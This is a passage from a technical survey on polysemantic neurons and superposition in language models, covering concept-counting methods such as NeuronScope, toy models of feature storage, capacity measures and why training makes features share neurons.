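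PRISM could cover more of a neuron's activations without lowering its label scores much. When Kopf and colleagues took excerpts from the top 25% of activations instead of the top 1%, the best labels scored just as well. The score fell to 0.74 for each of the middle two quarters and 0.69 for the lowest. Weaker activations may still represent clear concepts, because the test measures whether a label's texts activate the neuron more than ordinary text does. A correct label would score badly if the neuron represented its concept with a moderate activation.

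### NeuronScope: counting explanations

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) let the number of concepts vary in *NeuronScope*. They have GPT-4o write long explanations of a neuron's top-activating text, then split these into separate statements, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". An embedding model turns the statements into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. The number of groups is the neuron's concept count. The system then rewrites one statement from each group several times to better predict the neuron's activations, but this rewriting doesn't affect the count.

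These are the average counts, from an early layer to a late one:

| Layer (Llama / others) | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 5.05 | 2.48 | 2.29 |
| 10 / 9 | 5.53 | 2.49 | 2.37 |
| 20 / 18 | 4.70 | 2.22 | 2.26 |
| 31 / 25 | 4.48 | 2.32 | 2.42 |

Liu and colleagues say that neurons become more abstract and polysemantic in deeper layers, but the counts they report don't increase with depth. The counts differ more noticeably between models, with Llama's about twice as high as those of the other two. This agrees with PRISM's low label similarity for Llama, but the explanations also predicted Llama's activations less well, so both methods may just describe its neurons poorly. Gating alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because all three models have gated MLPs.

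The method counts groups of statements, which can be quite different from concepts. Liu and colleagues show every step for one Llama neuron. GPT-4o's first explanation was about calculation, and the others were about comments and faulty code. After splitting and clustering, six explanations remained, none of them about calculation, which was arguably the most distinct idea. One was about the plus sign in records of code changes, and the other five were about comments, symbols or incomplete code. A person might well combine those five into one or two concepts.

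Another neuron fires on American college towns such as Corvallis, Fort Collins and Rolla. NeuronScope produced three explanations for it: the token "Rolla", towns known for their institutions, and the names of any towns in the world. Each explanation covers most of the cases in the one before it, so this neuron would be at most faceted by Gurnee and colleagues' definition.

The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, can also affect the count. It treats statements that fit no group as noise, so the count can leave out a concept that GPT-4o mentions only once. By default, it never returns exactly one group. Unless Liu and colleagues changed this setting, a neuron with a single theme would get either no groups or at least two. The averages for Gemma and Qwen would then be close to two, the lowest possible count for a neuron with any groups.

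Like PRISM, NeuronScope starts from text that strongly activates the neuron, so it misses any concept whose text never enters the sample, even though it lets the number of groups vary.

### How common are polysemantic neurons?

There is no agreed figure for the share of a language model's neurons that are polysemantic. OpenAI's work on GPT-2 XL comes closest to a full survey. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only 1,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had a description that scored at least 0.8.

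The other 99.7% are not necessarily polysemantic. A neuron can score low because it responds to several things, because it responds to one thing that is hard to put into words, or because GPT-4 described it badly. A polysemantic neuron can also score high if the test text contains too few examples of its other concepts.

NeuronScope's averages don't provide a share either. Liu and colleagues chose the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often, which may well respond to more things than a typical neuron. A proper estimate of the share would require a random sample of neurons, text from across their whole range of activations (including negative ones), and a rule for deciding which responses are related.

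Many researchers have nevertheless treated polysemanticity as common enough to make neurons a poor unit of analysis. The 2024 paper *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, for example, says that interpretable features typically combine "extremely many neurons". It proposes replacing an MLP layer with a wider one in which few units are active at a time.

In 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenged this view. They traced circuits, the sets of units that cause a model to produce a particular output, and reported that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE latents. In other words, Arora and colleagues could explain the model's behaviour equally well with equally few units. They also used neurons to reproduce earlier findings that had relied on learned replacements for the MLP layers. (An informal project on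 Gemma-2-2B, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, likewise found that neurons chosen for their causal effect often looked interpretable.)

This is a good reason not to dismiss neurons as a unit of analysis, but it doesn't show that they are monosemantic. A circuit describes what happens on particular inputs, whereas polysemanticity depends on everything a neuron responds to across a corpus. The Pythia neuron that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven" could have a clear role in a sentence about arithmetic, because "International Coven" is very unlikely to occur there. A model could therefore have sparse circuits on every prompt even if most of its neurons were polysemantic.

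## Interference and feature capacity in toy models

Researchers don't know which features a language model uses, so they can't check a neuron's polysemanticity score against them. In a toy model, they choose the features, train a small network to store them, and read each feature's direction from the weights. Elhage and colleagues built the best-known example, and most later work on measuring superposition starts from it.

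### A small network with known features

The input is a list of $d$ numbers, one value $f_i$ for each feature. Each value is zero with a fixed probability, which is usually high, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The network compresses this list into a hidden vector $h$ of only $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

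Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is $w_i$, the direction of feature $i$. The decoder is "tied", which means that it reuses the encoder's weights. To read feature $i$, it takes the inner product of $h$ with $w_i$, adds a bias $b_i$, and replaces a negative result with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the loss

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2,$$

added up over many inputs, where the importance $I_i$ sets the cost of errors on feature $i$.

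After training, the length of $w_i$ is close to 1 if the network has stored feature $i$ and close to 0 if it has not. Whether the network stores a feature depends on how rare and how important the feature is.

### Reading interference from the weights

Combining the two steps gives $\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$, so the $d \times d$ matrix $W^\top W$ describes everything the network does to the features before the bias and the ReLU. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of a feature's direction, and it scales that feature's contribution to its own reading. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the amount that feature $j$ adds to the reading of feature $i$ when $j$ has the value 1. If every feature had its own dimension, $W^\top W$ would be the identity matrix.

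For five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, it is

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 \\ 0.31 & 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 \\ -0.81 & 0.31 & 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 \\ -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 & 1 & 0.31 \\ 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. The first column then gives the five readings. The ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero, which is correct, but features 2 and 5 still read 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would remove these errors and also lower the correct reading from 1 to 0.69.

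The network can compensate by making every direction about 20% longer, which requires a bias of −0.45. A value of 1 then comes out correctly, but 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 comes out as 0. Elhage and colleagues found that trained pentagons are a compromise, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

Interference causes errors when two features are active at once. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, each lowers the other's reading to 0.19. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, so it reads 0.62 although it is absent. Sparsity makes such inputs rare. In the experiment that produced a regular pentagon, each feature was active on 5% of inputs, so only about 2% of inputs contained two or more active features, while 20% contained exactly one.

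Interference can also make a reading more accurate. Suppose two features always have the same value $f$, and both are represented by the same vector, with a squared length of 0.5. Each feature contributes $0.5f$ to its own reading and interference from the other adds $0.5f$, so each reading is $0.5f + 0.5f = f$, the correct value. Prieto and colleagues found a realistic example when they trained the toy model on lists of the words that occur in passages of text. The word "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", which often appears in the same passage. The off-diagonal entries therefore measure potential errors, and the actual errors also depend on which features occur together.

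### Capacity as a fraction of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, summarise each feature's row of the matrix with one number, its capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

A feature's capacity is the squared overlap of its direction with itself, divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all feature directions, including its own. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and any overlap lowers it. A feature with a zero vector has a capacity of 0 by convention.

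Elhage and colleagues define a "feature dimensionality" that looks slightly different:

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2}, \qquad \hat w_i = \frac{w_i}{\|w_i\|}.$$

Multiplying the top and bottom by $\|w_i\|^2$ turns this into $C_i$, so the two names refer to the same quantity.

For regular arrangements of unit vectors, we can calculate it by hand:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Inner products with the other features | Sum of squares, including itself | Capacity |
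|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2, twice | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3, three times | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice | 5/2 | 2/5 |

An antipodal pair is two features that point in opposite directions. In every row, the capacity equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of features.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. They found that capacities clustered at these fractions and at 3/8, the capacity of each feature when eight are arranged as a square antiprism in three dimensions. They describe the geometry as almost "too elegant to be true" and suspect it is at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

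#### What the fraction means

Capacity, loosely described as a fraction of a dimension, also has a statistical meaning. Scherlis and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $C_i$ is the squared correlation between a feature and its tied readout before the bias and ReLU. A linear readout of one feature in a pentagon therefore explains 40% of that feature's variance.

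This helps to explain why capacities have a fixed budget. They can add up to at most the rank of $W$, which is the number of independent directions among the features and cannot exceed $m$. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof. Let $F = WW^\top$, and let $F^+$ be its pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse within the space that the feature directions span. The denominator of $C_i$ is $q_i = w_i^\top F w_i$. If we also write $s_i = w_i^\top F^+ w_i$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

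$$q_i s_i \ge \|w_i\|^4.$$

Dividing by $q_i$ shows that $C_i \le s_i$. Adding up over all features,

$$\sum_i C_i \;\le\; \sum_i s_i \;=\; \mathrm{tr}(F^+F) \;=\; \mathrm{rank}(W) \;\le\; m.$$

The quantity $s_i$ is the share of the feature's variance that the best linear readout explains, under the same assumptions about the features. Scherlis and colleagues suggest it as an alternative definition of capacity. The two definitions agree whenever the capacities add up to the whole budget, as they do for every arrangement in the table.

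The two measures of capacity can differ in other cases. For example, take two features in a plane with unit directions 60 degrees apart. Their inner product is 0.5, so each has a capacity of $1/(1 + 0.25)$, or 0.8. But the directions are independent, so a linear decoder with its own weights can recover both features exactly, and each has an alternative capacity of 1. A capacity below 1 can therefore reflect a poor choice of decoder, with no loss of information.

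Trained toy models use nearly the whole budget. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 of them with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, and the capacities added up to approximately $m$ throughout. The average capacity in such a model is therefore uninformative, because it is always about $m/d$, which is known before training. It is more informative to measure how the network divides the budget among the features.

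#### The least possible overlap

There is a similar limit for the layer as a whole. If all $d$ directions have length 1 and $d > m$, Shi and colleagues state that

$$\sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

The eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ add up to $d$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is therefore at least $d^2/m$, with equality when those $m$ eigenvalues are equal. This sum equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Subtracting the $d$ ones on the diagonal gives the bound, which is that the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least $d^2/m - d$.

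Five features in two dimensions must have a total squared overlap of at least $5 \times 3/2 = 7.5$. Each feature in the pentagon has a total squared overlap of 1.5 with the other four, so the pentagon reaches this minimum.

A small total overlap doesn't guarantee a small overlap for every pair. The Welch bound, a related result, sets a minimum of 0.61 for the largest overlap among five features in a plane, and the pentagon's largest overlap is 0.81. The triangle meets the bound for three features in a plane, since its overlaps are all 0.5 and the largest overlap can't be any lower.

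### From a feature's capacity to a neuron's mixture

Capacity is defined for each feature, so it does not measure how many features a particular neuron mixes. In the basic toy model, that number is not fixed, because the hidden layer has no nonlinearity and therefore no privileged basis.

The question makes more sense when a nonlinearity follows $W$, as in the networks that Scherlis and colleagues study. Coordinate $k$ of $Wf$ is then the input to neuron $k$, and row $k$ of $W$ gives that neuron's weight on each feature. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer. They drew each neuron's weights as a stack of bars and classified a neuron as polysemantic if its stack contained more than one feature.

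The participation ratio, used earlier to count concepts, can summarise such a stack. For neuron $k$'s squared weights, it is

$$N_k = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_{ki}^2\right)^2}{\sum_i W_{ki}^4}.$$

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses a participation ratio in the same toy model to estimate how many features the whole layer represents, not how many each neuron does. The per-neuron counts below are an original calculation from the geometry, not published results.

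If one direction of the pentagon lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron has weights of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Their squares add up to 2.5 and their fourth powers to 1.875, so the effective count is $6.25/1.875$, or 3.3. The second neuron has different weights (0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59 and −0.95) but the same count. Both neurons have a count of 3.3 however we rotate the pentagon.

| Arrangement | Capacity of each feature | Effective count of each neuron |
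|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal pair along the neuron axes | 1 | 1 |
| Orthogonal pair rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 2 |
| Triangle | 2/3 | 2 |
| Antipodal pair on one neuron | 1/2 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 3/4 | 1.7 to 4, depending on the rotation |
| Pentagon | 2/5 | 3.3 |

Three of these arrangements have neurons with an effective count of 2, but their features have capacities of 1, 2/3 and 1/2. Only the first has no overlap, so a researcher who knew only that each neuron mixes two features could not tell whether the layer was in superposition. Conversely, the features of a tetrahedron always have a capacity of 3/4, although a neuron that reads them can look fairly clean or completely mixed.

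If every neuron has an effective count of exactly 1, no two features share a neuron, so all the feature directions are orthogonal and there is no interference.

Unlike scores based on activating inputs, the count also treats positive and negative weights alike. With a ReLU, a feature can't activate a neuron that gives it a negative weight. In the pentagon above, only three features can activate the first neuron and only two can activate the second. Counting just those features gives 1.4 and 1.7 instead of 3.3 for both. Someone looking at the first neuron's top activations would see mostly one feature and might reasonably call the neuron monosemantic.

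How many features each neuron must mix also depends on how the features are grouped. In Elhage and colleagues' model, features often form small groups, such as antipodal pairs, with each group at right angles to the others. Scherlis and colleagues point out that a suitable rotation could then give each neuron only a few features. Their own model computes a sum of squared features instead of reconstructing its input, and all the features that share dimensions form one large group, so no rotation can prevent its neurons from mixing many of them. Both models can use their whole capacity budget, so total capacity isn't enough to predict how many features each neuron will mix.

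### Packing degree and superposition benefit

A feature's capacity and a neuron's effective count both describe weights. Neither establishes how many features a decoder can actually read back. Shi and colleagues' packing degree does measure this, for a given tolerance and set of decoders. They also propose the superposition benefit, which compares the error of a code with the error of the best code that has no overlap:

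$$S(W) = \min_{W'\ \text{orthogonal}} \mathrm{error}(W') \;-\; \mathrm{error}(W).$$

Here $W'$ has the same dimensions as $W$, and its nonzero directions are all at right angles to each other, so it can store at most $m$ features. Each error is the squared error summed over all features, using the best decoder in the allowed set. A positive benefit means that sharing dimensions lowers the error.

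Their example is the earlier code for two features in one dimension, $h = f_1 - f_2$, an antipodal pair. Each feature is again present with probability $p = 0.05$. An orthogonal code can store only one of the two features. It recovers that one perfectly and estimates the other by its average, so the error is the other feature's variance, $p(1-p) = 0.0475$.

In the antipodal code, the two features cancel on one input in 400, which gives a ReLU decoder a total error of about 0.0050. The superposition benefit is therefore 0.0425, so sharing the dimension removes nearly 90% of the error.

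A linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. The two halves add up to the variance of one feature, so the total error is again 0.0475. The network would get the same error by dropping one feature, and the benefit is zero for every value of $p$.

| Measure ($p = 0.05$, tolerance 0.1) | Linear decoder | ReLU decoder |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ for each feature | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Packing degree | 0 | 2 |
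| Superposition benefit | 0 | 0.0425 |

The weights and each feature's capacity of 1/2 are the same in both columns. The first column shows this layer storing nothing in superposition, while the second shows it holding twice as many features as it has dimensions.

(Shi and colleagues also give a simpler comparison in which the orthogonal code guesses zero for the missing feature. Its error is then $p$, against $2p^2$ for the antipodal code, so sharing wins whenever $p$ is below one half. They note that the difference between these errors isn't quite the superposition benefit, because guessing the average does better than guessing zero.)

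### Why the answer depends on the decoder

The lack of benefit in the linear column extends to any uncorrelated features with equal variance, because even the best linear decoder leaves an error of at least $d - m$ times the variance of one feature. For the pentagon, this minimum is three variances, the same error as storing two features and dropping the other three. A network that decodes such features linearly therefore gains nothing by storing them in superposition.

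A nonlinear decoder recovers features from the same pentagon much better than a linear one. Suppose each feature is binary and present 5% of the time. A linear decoder has an $R^2$ of 0.40 for each feature, which matches the capacity. A ReLU decoder whose bias removes the overlap of 0.31 has an $R^2$ of about 0.87, and most of the remaining error comes from inputs with two features that partly cancel. Capacity describes what a linear readout recovers from features like these, so a low capacity doesn't mean the network has stored a feature badly.

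A capacity of 1/2 doesn't guarantee that a nonlinear decoder can recover a feature, because capacity squares the overlaps between features and so ignores their signs. If the two features in one dimension pointed the same way instead of in opposite directions, each would still have a capacity of 1/2. But $h$ would be $f_1 + f_2$, so a decoder couldn't tell from a reading of 1 which feature was present. No decoder, however complicated, could achieve an $R^2$ above 0.5.

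Some combinations of features are impossible to separate for the same reason. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this by storing red, green and blue as a triangle in a plane. The three directions add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours leaves the hidden vector unchanged. Dark red (1/3, 0, 0) therefore has the same vector as salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3). If each colour can use at most two of the three components, every vector corresponds to only one colour, but this rules out salmon and white. Whether features can be recovered therefore also depends on which inputs occur.

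Allowing every decoder, rather than choosing one, makes the packing degree nearly meaningless. For example, we can store ten features that are either 0 or 1 in a single dimension as $h = f_1 + 2f_2 + 4f_3 + \dots + 512f_{10}$. Every combination gives a different whole number, so a decoder that writes $h$ in binary recovers all ten features perfectly. The packing degree is then 10, and we can make it as large as we like by adding more features.

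Precision sets the limit in this case. Shi and colleagues explain that if each coordinate lies between $-R$ and $R$ and a decoder can only distinguish values at least $\delta$ apart, then $m$ coordinates can hold at most $m \log_2(1 + 2R/\delta)$ bits. With a range from −1 to 1 and a resolution of 0.01, each dimension can hold at most 7.65 bits, which is too few for ten unrestricted binary features.

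Whether a toy model succeeds also depends on how success is defined. Ivanitskiy and colleagues require only that the model's ReLU decoder give a positive reading for exactly the features present. If red and green are both present at full strength in the triangle, the decoder without a bias reads 0.5 for each of them and 0 for the third colour. It identifies the right colours but halves both values, so it passes this test but would do badly on squared error.

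By this criterion, a layer with $m$ dimensions and evenly spread directions can handle any combination of up to roughly $\sqrt m$ active features. If the active features are selected at random and we accept a small chance of failure, this limit rises to roughly $m/\log d$. Both figures omit constant factors.

Shi and colleagues collect similar results for recovering the feature values themselves. Suppose up to $k$ of the $d$ features can be active at once. A single linear decoder that works for every such input needs a width that grows almost in proportion to $k^2$. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the smallest set of features that explains the hidden vector, can work with about $k \log(d/k)$ dimensions if the directions are suitable. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the width needed for linear decoding, but slightly less than doubles it for sparse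 optimisation. The two results use different standards of accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that a layer can be wide enough for sparse optimisation and far too narrow for a linear decoder.

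## Why training makes features share neurons

When a layer has fewer dimensions than there are useful features, it can store some features without overlap and drop the rest, or store more of them with some overlap. The inputs and the loss determine which happens. Training can also put two features on one neuron while other neurons stay unused. So a mixed neuron or a low feature capacity (the fraction of a dimension that one feature gets) has several possible causes.

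### A model with an exact solution

Scherlis and colleagues chose a network simple enough to calculate the best use of its dimensions. Its inputs are $d$ independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and its task is to compute a weighted sum of their squares:

$$y = \sum_i v_i f_i^2.$$

The weight $v_i$ is the feature's importance. The network maps the features to $m$ hidden numbers, $h = Wf$, squares each one, and adds up the results with a bias $b$. Multiplying out the squares gives

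$$\hat y = \sum_i \|w_i\|^2 f_i^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_i f_j + b.$$

The first sum has the same form as the target and matches it when every squared length $n_i = \|w_i\|^2$ equals $v_i$. The second sum is pure error, because the target contains no products of different features. With the best bias, the average squared error splits in the same way:

$$L = (\kappa - 1)\sum_i (n_i - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

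The first part measures how badly the network captures the true correlations between the output and each squared feature. The second measures the spurious correlations that appear whenever two feature directions overlap, which Scherlis and colleagues call "hallucinated correlations".

The symbol $\kappa$ denotes the kurtosis, which here equals the average of $f_i^4$. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. If a feature is nonzero with probability $p$ and its nonzero values are uniformly distributed over a range centered on zero, the kurtosis is $9/(5p)$. A kurtosis of 10 then means the feature is nonzero on 18% of inputs.

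Kurtosis affects only the first part of the loss. The variance of $f_i^2$ is $\kappa - 1$, while the product of two different features has a variance of 1 whatever the kurtosis. A higher kurtosis therefore increases the loss from dropping a feature but not the loss from letting two features overlap.

### Why the threshold is 3

If a network has three dimensions for six features of importance 1, storing three features cleanly and dropping the others gives a loss of $3(\kappa - 1)$. If all six share the space equally, each has a capacity of 1/2 and a best squared length of $(\kappa - 1)/(\kappa + 1)$, which gives a loss of $12(\kappa - 1)/(\kappa + 1)$.

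| Kurtosis | Loss if three features are dropped | Loss if all six share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 27 | 9.8 |

Sharing has the lower loss when $\kappa + 1$ is greater than 4, so the two options tie at a kurtosis of exactly 3.

Scherlis and colleagues show that the same threshold holds for any mix of importances. For fixed lengths, the spurious part of the loss that belongs to feature $i$ is $2n_i^2(1/C_i - 1)$, where $C_i$ is the feature's capacity. A little more capacity for feature $i$ therefore lowers the loss at the rate

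$$\frac{2n_i^2}{C_i^2} = 2\left(\frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i}{(\kappa-3)\,C_i + 2}\right)^2.$$

The right-hand side uses the best length for each capacity. If $\kappa$ is above 3, the denominator grows with $C_i$, so further increases in capacity help the feature less and less. If $\kappa$ is below 3, they help more and more, so the best allocation gives each of the $m$ most important features a whole dimension and the others nothing.

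When giving a feature more capacity has diminishing returns, all features with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1 have the same marginal benefit at the optimum. Otherwise, moving some capacity to a feature that gained more from it would lower the loss. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit stays above this common level up to a capacity of 1, and the network drops it if the benefit is below that level from the start.

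Sparsity matters in this model because it raises kurtosis, but the sparsity needed for sharing to help depends on how the nonzero values are distributed. If they are all +1 or −1 before rescaling, the kurtosis is $1/p$, so sharing helps when features are active on less than a third of inputs. If they follow a normal distribution, the kurtosis is $3/p$, and any sparsity is enough.

### Six features in three dimensions

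Now let five features have an importance of 1 and the sixth an importance of $V$, with a kurtosis of 10. For features that share dimensions, equal marginal benefits mean that

$$\frac{9v_i}{7C_i + 2} = \lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C_i = \frac{1}{7}\left(\frac{9v_i}{\lambda} - 2\right).$$

The same $\lambda$ applies to all of them. The network uses its whole budget of three dimensions, so the six capacities add up to 3:

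$$\frac{1}{7}\left(\frac{9(5+V)}{\lambda} - 12\right) = 3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{9(5+V)}{33}.$$

Putting this back into the formula gives the sixth feature's capacity:

$$C_6 = \frac{1}{7}\left(\frac{33V}{5+V} - 2\right).$$

It reaches 0 when $33V = 2(5+V)$, which means $V = 10/31$, or about 0.32. It reaches 1 when $33V = 9(5+V)$, which means $V = 45/24$, or 1.875.

| Importance of the sixth feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each other feature |
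|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 |

At a kurtosis of 100, the range of importances that leads to sharing widens to 0.03–2.43. It narrows to a single point at a kurtosis of 3, where the sixth feature jumps from having no dimension to having a whole one as its importance passes 1.

A feature's capacity therefore depends on both the feature itself and the features it competes with. With an importance of 1.5, the sixth feature gets 0.80 of a dimension. If the importance of the other five rose to 2, it would get only 0.33, even though its inputs and its role in the task would not change. We can't infer a feature's absolute importance, or how much room the layer has, from the feature's capacity alone.

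### Phase diagrams of the ReLU model

Elhage and colleagues drew the first phase diagrams of superposition, which show the outcome of training for each combination of sparsity and importance. They trained the ReLU model from the last section to reconstruct its features. In one example, the model has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. With dense inputs, it gives the two most important features a dimension each and doesn't represent the other three. When each feature is zero on 80% of inputs, the four most important form two antipodal pairs, and at 90% all five form a pentagon.

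Scherlis and colleagues trained models with quadratic, ReLU and GELU nonlinearities and found the same pattern in each. At mild sparsity, a feature switches abruptly from having no capacity to having a whole dimension as it becomes more important. At higher sparsity, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. This suggests that competition for capacity does not depend on one particular loss.

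In the quadratic model, capacity rises smoothly through the shared region, as in the table above. In the ReLU model, it stays close to 1/2 over a wide range, presumably because the features form antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, the ReLU model also makes a feature share dimensions when it is orders of magnitude more important than any other, which never happens in the quadratic model.

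When features are equally important, the quadratic model gives them all the same capacity if the kurtosis is above 3, so the network drops none of them. By contrast, *Emergent phases of superposition* studies the ReLU model with equal importances and describes a partial phase, in which features overlap but the network drops some of them.

#### Small groups or one large one

The models also differ in the geometry described in the last section. The ReLU model tends to form small groups of features at right angles to each other, while the quadratic model forms one large group.

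One reason features share neurons is that the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Two features in opposite directions cause no error when only one of them is active, so these antipodal pairs add little to the loss. In the quadratic model, the loss depends only on the square of each overlap, so opposite directions are no better than identical ones.

Scherlis and colleagues give another reason, based on the lengths of the directions. When a network uses its whole capacity budget, the squared lengths within each group are proportional to the capacities. The best solution for the quadratic model has this same proportionality. The ReLU model seems to benefit from lengths that vary more freely, which is possible when each small group is scaled separately, but the capacities in each group must then add up to a whole number.

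That last condition rules out small groups in most versions of the worked example. When $V$ is 0.5, the capacities are 1/7 for the sixth feature and 4/7 for each of the others, and only all six together add up to a whole number. When $V$ is 1, three antipodal pairs would have exactly the same loss as one large group. The finding of one large group is therefore partly due to unequal importances.

Shi and colleagues add that a phase diagram shows the solution that training reached, which may not be the best one. They also describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for two features in one dimension, using a ReLU model without a bias. When both features are dense and important, they can end up pointing in the same direction, each with a weight of about 0.71, so the network outputs the average of the two for each feature. The usual account predicts that at such low sparsity one feature would get the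 dimension to itself.

### Sharing with room to spare

In the cases so far, features shared dimensions because there were fewer dimensions than features. Lecomte and colleagues show in *Incidental polysemanticity* that training can also put two features on one neuron when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Their network resembles the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues. It has $n$ features, at least as many hidden neurons $m$, and no biases. Each training input contains exactly one feature. The main addition is an L1 penalty on the sum of the absolute hidden activations, which encourages the network to use few neurons at a time. The penalty also gives the hidden layer a privileged basis, because rotating the activations changes the sum.

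Training acts on each feature direction $w_i$ in three ways:

1. Reconstruction pushes its length towards 1. The push on each weight is proportional to the weight's current size.
2. Interference pushes apart any two directions with a positive inner product.
3. The L1 penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength, $\beta$.

If we ignore interference, and some constants, the size of a weight changes at the rate

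$$(1 - \|w_i\|^2)\,|w_{ik}| - \beta.$$

Weights larger than $\beta/(1 - \|w_i\|^2)$ grow and smaller ones shrink. If $\beta$ is 0.001 and the squared length is 0.99, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.15 grows while a weight of 0.05 shrinks. As the length approaches 1, the threshold rises and eliminates more weights, until only one is left. The neuron that happened to start with the largest weight usually ends up representing the feature.

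Two features can have the same winner by chance. This happens with probability $1/m$ for each pair, and what follows depends on the signs of the weights. If both are positive or both negative, the features interfere and at least one is pushed off the neuron. If the signs differ, the interference is negative and the ReLU in the decoder removes it. Nothing then separates the two features, and they stay together. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and half of all collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

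$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

Lecomte and colleagues tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to $1/m$, as predicted, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The layer would need over 16,000 neurons for the expected number to fall below one.

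One of the two features on such a neuron produces negative activations, so a score based on the highest activations would miss it.

The result depends heavily on showing the network one feature at a time, because then two features on the same neuron never cancel. A commenter on the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features appeared independently and often enough to coincide. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that this assumption matters but argued that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. They had not tested how often features can coincide before the effect disappears.

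L1 penalties on activations are also uncommon in modern networks. The later paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that noise in the neurons can have the same effect, so the mechanism does not require this penalty.

### When overlap helps

In the models above, features are independent or never occur together. In real data, many features do occur together, and their overlap can then be useful, as with "December" and "Christmas" in the last section. Prieto and colleagues also explain when training favours this kind of overlap.

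Sharing neurons works best when the features vary together in a limited number of ways. If all the variation in $d$ features lies within $m$ dimensions of feature space, a linear network with $m$ hidden dimensions can reconstruct every feature exactly, even though the features' directions overlap. Correlated features contribute the part of each feature's reconstructed value that its own direction does not.

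The linear solution also needs smaller weights. If the network stores features separately and uses a ReLU to remove interference, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about $d$. In the linear solution they add up to only $m$. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the total is 1,000 instead of 10,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, favours the linear solution for this reason. A very narrow layer also favours it.

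Changing only the number of hidden dimensions can switch a network between the two kinds of overlap. Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 12 features with circular correlations, like those between the months of the year. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle that matched the correlations. With six to ten, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension.

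In networks trained on word lists from Wikipedia, the clearest evidence that overlap between features can help reconstruction comes from comparing a word alone with the same word in context. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had an $R^2$ above 0.5 on real passages but close to zero when presented alone. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words made its reconstruction more accurate. If overlap only made reconstruction less accurate, each word would be easiest to reconstruct alone.

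Both kinds of overlap can occur in the same network. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words at an $R^2$ threshold of 0.5. Another 4,073 words required a nonlinear decoder. By this loose standard, the packing degree is about 5.7 words per dimension.

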